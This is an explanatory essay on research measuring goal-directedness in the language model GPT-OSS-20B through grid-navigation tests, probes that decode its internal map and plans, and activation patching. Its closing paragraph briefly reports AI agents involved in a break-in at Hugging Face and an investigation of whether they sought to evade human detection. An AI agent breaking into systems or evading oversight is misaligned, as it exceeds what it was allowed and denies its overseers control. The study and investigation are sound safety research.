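Arghal and colleagues examined both the behavior and the internals of GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI. They asked it to move through a grid to a goal square, one step at a time and in as few steps as possible. The model saw the whole grid as text, with a letter or symbol for each square. It could reason before each move, but only briefly, because at higher reasoning effort it failed to finish reasoning about the largest and most crowded grids.

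The grids had five sizes, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and six densities of obstacles, from an open floor to a maze with no loops. There were ten grids for each combination, or 300 in total, and the model attempted each one ten times. Arghal and colleagues also tried hiding parts of the grid, but the model then retraced its steps, walked into walls and headed for known dead ends. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, had most of the same problems. Arghal and colleagues gave up this version because they could not tell a lack of ability from a lack of goal-directedness. Everitt and colleagues tried to solve the same problem by correcting for ability.

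When the model could see the whole grid, every move it made on open floors was the best available or tied for best, compared with 66.6% of its moves in the densest mazes.

They next altered the grids without changing their difficulty, by reflecting them, rotating them by 90 degrees, swapping rows and columns, and exchanging the start and the goal. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on the model's performance. This is evidence against the model following some mechanical rules, such as "prefer to go right", which would do well in some grids and badly in their mirror images.

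### The useless key

In the last behavioral experiments, Arghal and colleagues first blocked the way to the goal with a locked door. The model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. They then removed the door, so the key had no use. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key.

This closely resembles the psychologists' devaluation test, with the key in place of the food. The share of runs in which the model took the key fell from 100% to 17%, so it had mostly been fetching the key to open the door. A network that followed Barnett's rule would have taken the key every time.

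The 75% figure is less dramatic than it sounds. It describes only the mistakes, which were about 3% of the model's moves. Perhaps half of all random mistakes would also go towards the key, because on an open floor two of the four directions usually lead closer to any given square.

Another grid had two equally short routes, one of which passed over a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, and it reached the goal slightly less often than in an identical grid without a key (71.4% compared with 75.5%). Arghal and colleagues suggested that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games, and that it did not always suppress this association. Their instructions to the model may also have contributed, because they explained at length how keys and doors work, even when the grid had no door.

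### Reading the model's map

An agent may miss the goal because it is wrong about where things are, so Arghal and colleagues tried to find out what the model believed about the grid. They used *probes*, small classifiers that learn to predict some fact from a network's internal activity. They recorded the activity just after the model had read the grid and just before it began to reason. They then trained the probe to use this recording and a square's coordinates to label the square as the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. Applying the probe to every square produced what they called a cognitive map, after Tolman's work on rats.

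The maps were about 70% accurate overall and at most 75.7% accurate, on 11-by-11 grids. A simpler, linear probe reached only 39.1% on those grids, which suggests that the model encodes the information in a complicated way. The overall figure is hard to interpret because the squares around the edge are always walls. They make up a third of an 11-by-11 map, and a probe can get them right using only the grid's size and the squares' coordinates.

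Depending on the size of the grid, the probe correctly labeled the goal square 83% to 99% of the time and the agent's square 72% to 100% of the time, but it also gave these labels to several neighboring squares. When Arghal and colleagues took only the most probable square for each, it was on average less than two steps from the true position, even in the largest grids. So the model seems to represent roughly where it and the goal are, with little detail about the walls.

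They then asked whether the model's moves made sense on its own map:

| Grid size | Moves that were best on the real grid | Moves that were best on the decoded map | Wrong moves that were best on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

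On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right if the decoded map had been accurate. Arghal and colleagues concluded that many of the model's failures come from a poor picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. A purely behavioral test lacks this kind of evidence, since a confused agent and an indifferent one may make the same wrong turn.

The decoded map did not predict the moves better than the real grid at any of the five sizes. Arghal and colleagues thought this might be because they had reduced a blurred picture to a single square. When they allowed 3, 5 or 10 candidate positions for the agent and the goal, the maps accounted for more of the moves than the real grid. But extra candidates make it easier for any move to count as right, which weakens that result. If two candidate goals lie on opposite sides of the agent, every direction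 may be best for one of them. This is a mild form of the triviality problem, and a comparison with random moves would show how serious it is.

### Reading the model's plans

Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves from its activity before the first move. After the model had reasoned, the best version got the first move right 66.5% of the time, compared with 41.5% before reasoning and 25% for random guessing. Longer plans were easier to decode before reasoning, when the probe got all of the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. The accuracy of the decoded map also fell, from 75% before reasoning to 60% after. Arghal and colleagues took these results to mean that reasoning shifts the model's activity from the layout of the grid towards the next move.

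A powerful probe might solve the maze itself instead of reading a plan from the model. As a safeguard, the probe had to predict all ten moves at once, so that it couldn't build later moves on its earlier predictions. The experiment also compared probes of different sizes, since a larger one should do better if the probe were solving the maze, but the middle size did best overall.

These controls don't rule out a simpler explanation. Routes often continue in the same direction, so a probe that can read only the first move could predict that move five times. If a route kept its direction 65% of the time from one step to the next (an invented figure), this method would get all five steps right in 0.415 × 0.65⁴ ≈ 7.4% of cases, about as often as the actual probe. The evidence that the model represents its next move is therefore good, but the evidence that it represents longer plans is much weaker.

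### What a decoded goal shows

The probe found the approximate position of a square that the prompt had marked with a G. That is enough to reject the idea that the model moves without registering where the square is, but it does not show that the model represents the square as its goal. A model told to avoid the square, or to describe the grid, would also need to represent its position. One could test for a goal by giving the model the same grid with different instructions and seeing whether anything inside it changes from representing "the square marked G" to representing "the square to reach".

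Barnett's nearest-key network would probably pass the same test. To move towards a key, it has to register where the key is, so a probe could read the key's position from its activity. Decoding a location therefore can't show whether a network has a goal or is following a rule.

The tester's choices also limit what the probe can find. Arghal and colleagues trained theirs to sort squares into categories they had chosen, much as a user of MEG chooses target variables, so it could not have discovered a goal that nobody had listed. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* similarly argues that behavioral and mechanistic approaches both depend on assumptions.

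Changing the information inside a model is a stronger test than reading it. Arghal and colleagues took pairs of 7-by-7 grids in which a different position for the agent or the goal changed the best move, and made sure that the model got both right. They then copied internal activity from one run into the other to see whether the model would switch its move. Copying a single layer of the network never switched the move in 456 attempts. Copying all the layers at once did, but only when the copying was done at the part of the text that describes the grid or at the last point before the answer. In a control where the move should have stayed the same, it did all 144 times.

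Replacing the model's activity for the grid at every layer is close to giving it a different grid, so the success of that change reveals little about how the model stores a goal. The main maps came from a single layer, at markers between the grid and the reasoning, and changing one layer at those markers had no effect on the move. The map may be a by-product that the model doesn't use, or the model may keep the same information in many places, so that changing one copy makes no difference. Arghal and colleagues favored the second explanation but left the question of cause open.

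*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, includes this kind of evidence in its criteria. The criteria cover simple physical systems, living things and AI, and they require a mechanism that stores information about a goal and keeps that information stable. For the grid model, a demanding test of this sort would be to alter the stored position of the goal and see whether the model then heads for the new position from many different starting squares. GPT-OSS-20B has not passed such a test, though no one has shown that it would fail. Even this test of the model's internals would depend on behavior, because the result would be judged by where the model goes.

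Investigators of real incidents have used a simpler method. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which three people spent six days at OpenAI studying the break-in at Hugging Face. They used no formal measure of goal-directedness. Instead, they inferred motives from what the agents did and the reasoning they wrote, and judged, for example, that the agents rarely seemed motivated to evade detection by humans. They relied heavily on OpenAI's own models to read the transcripts. They couldn't run the main model involved, so they couldn't see what it would have done in a different situation.
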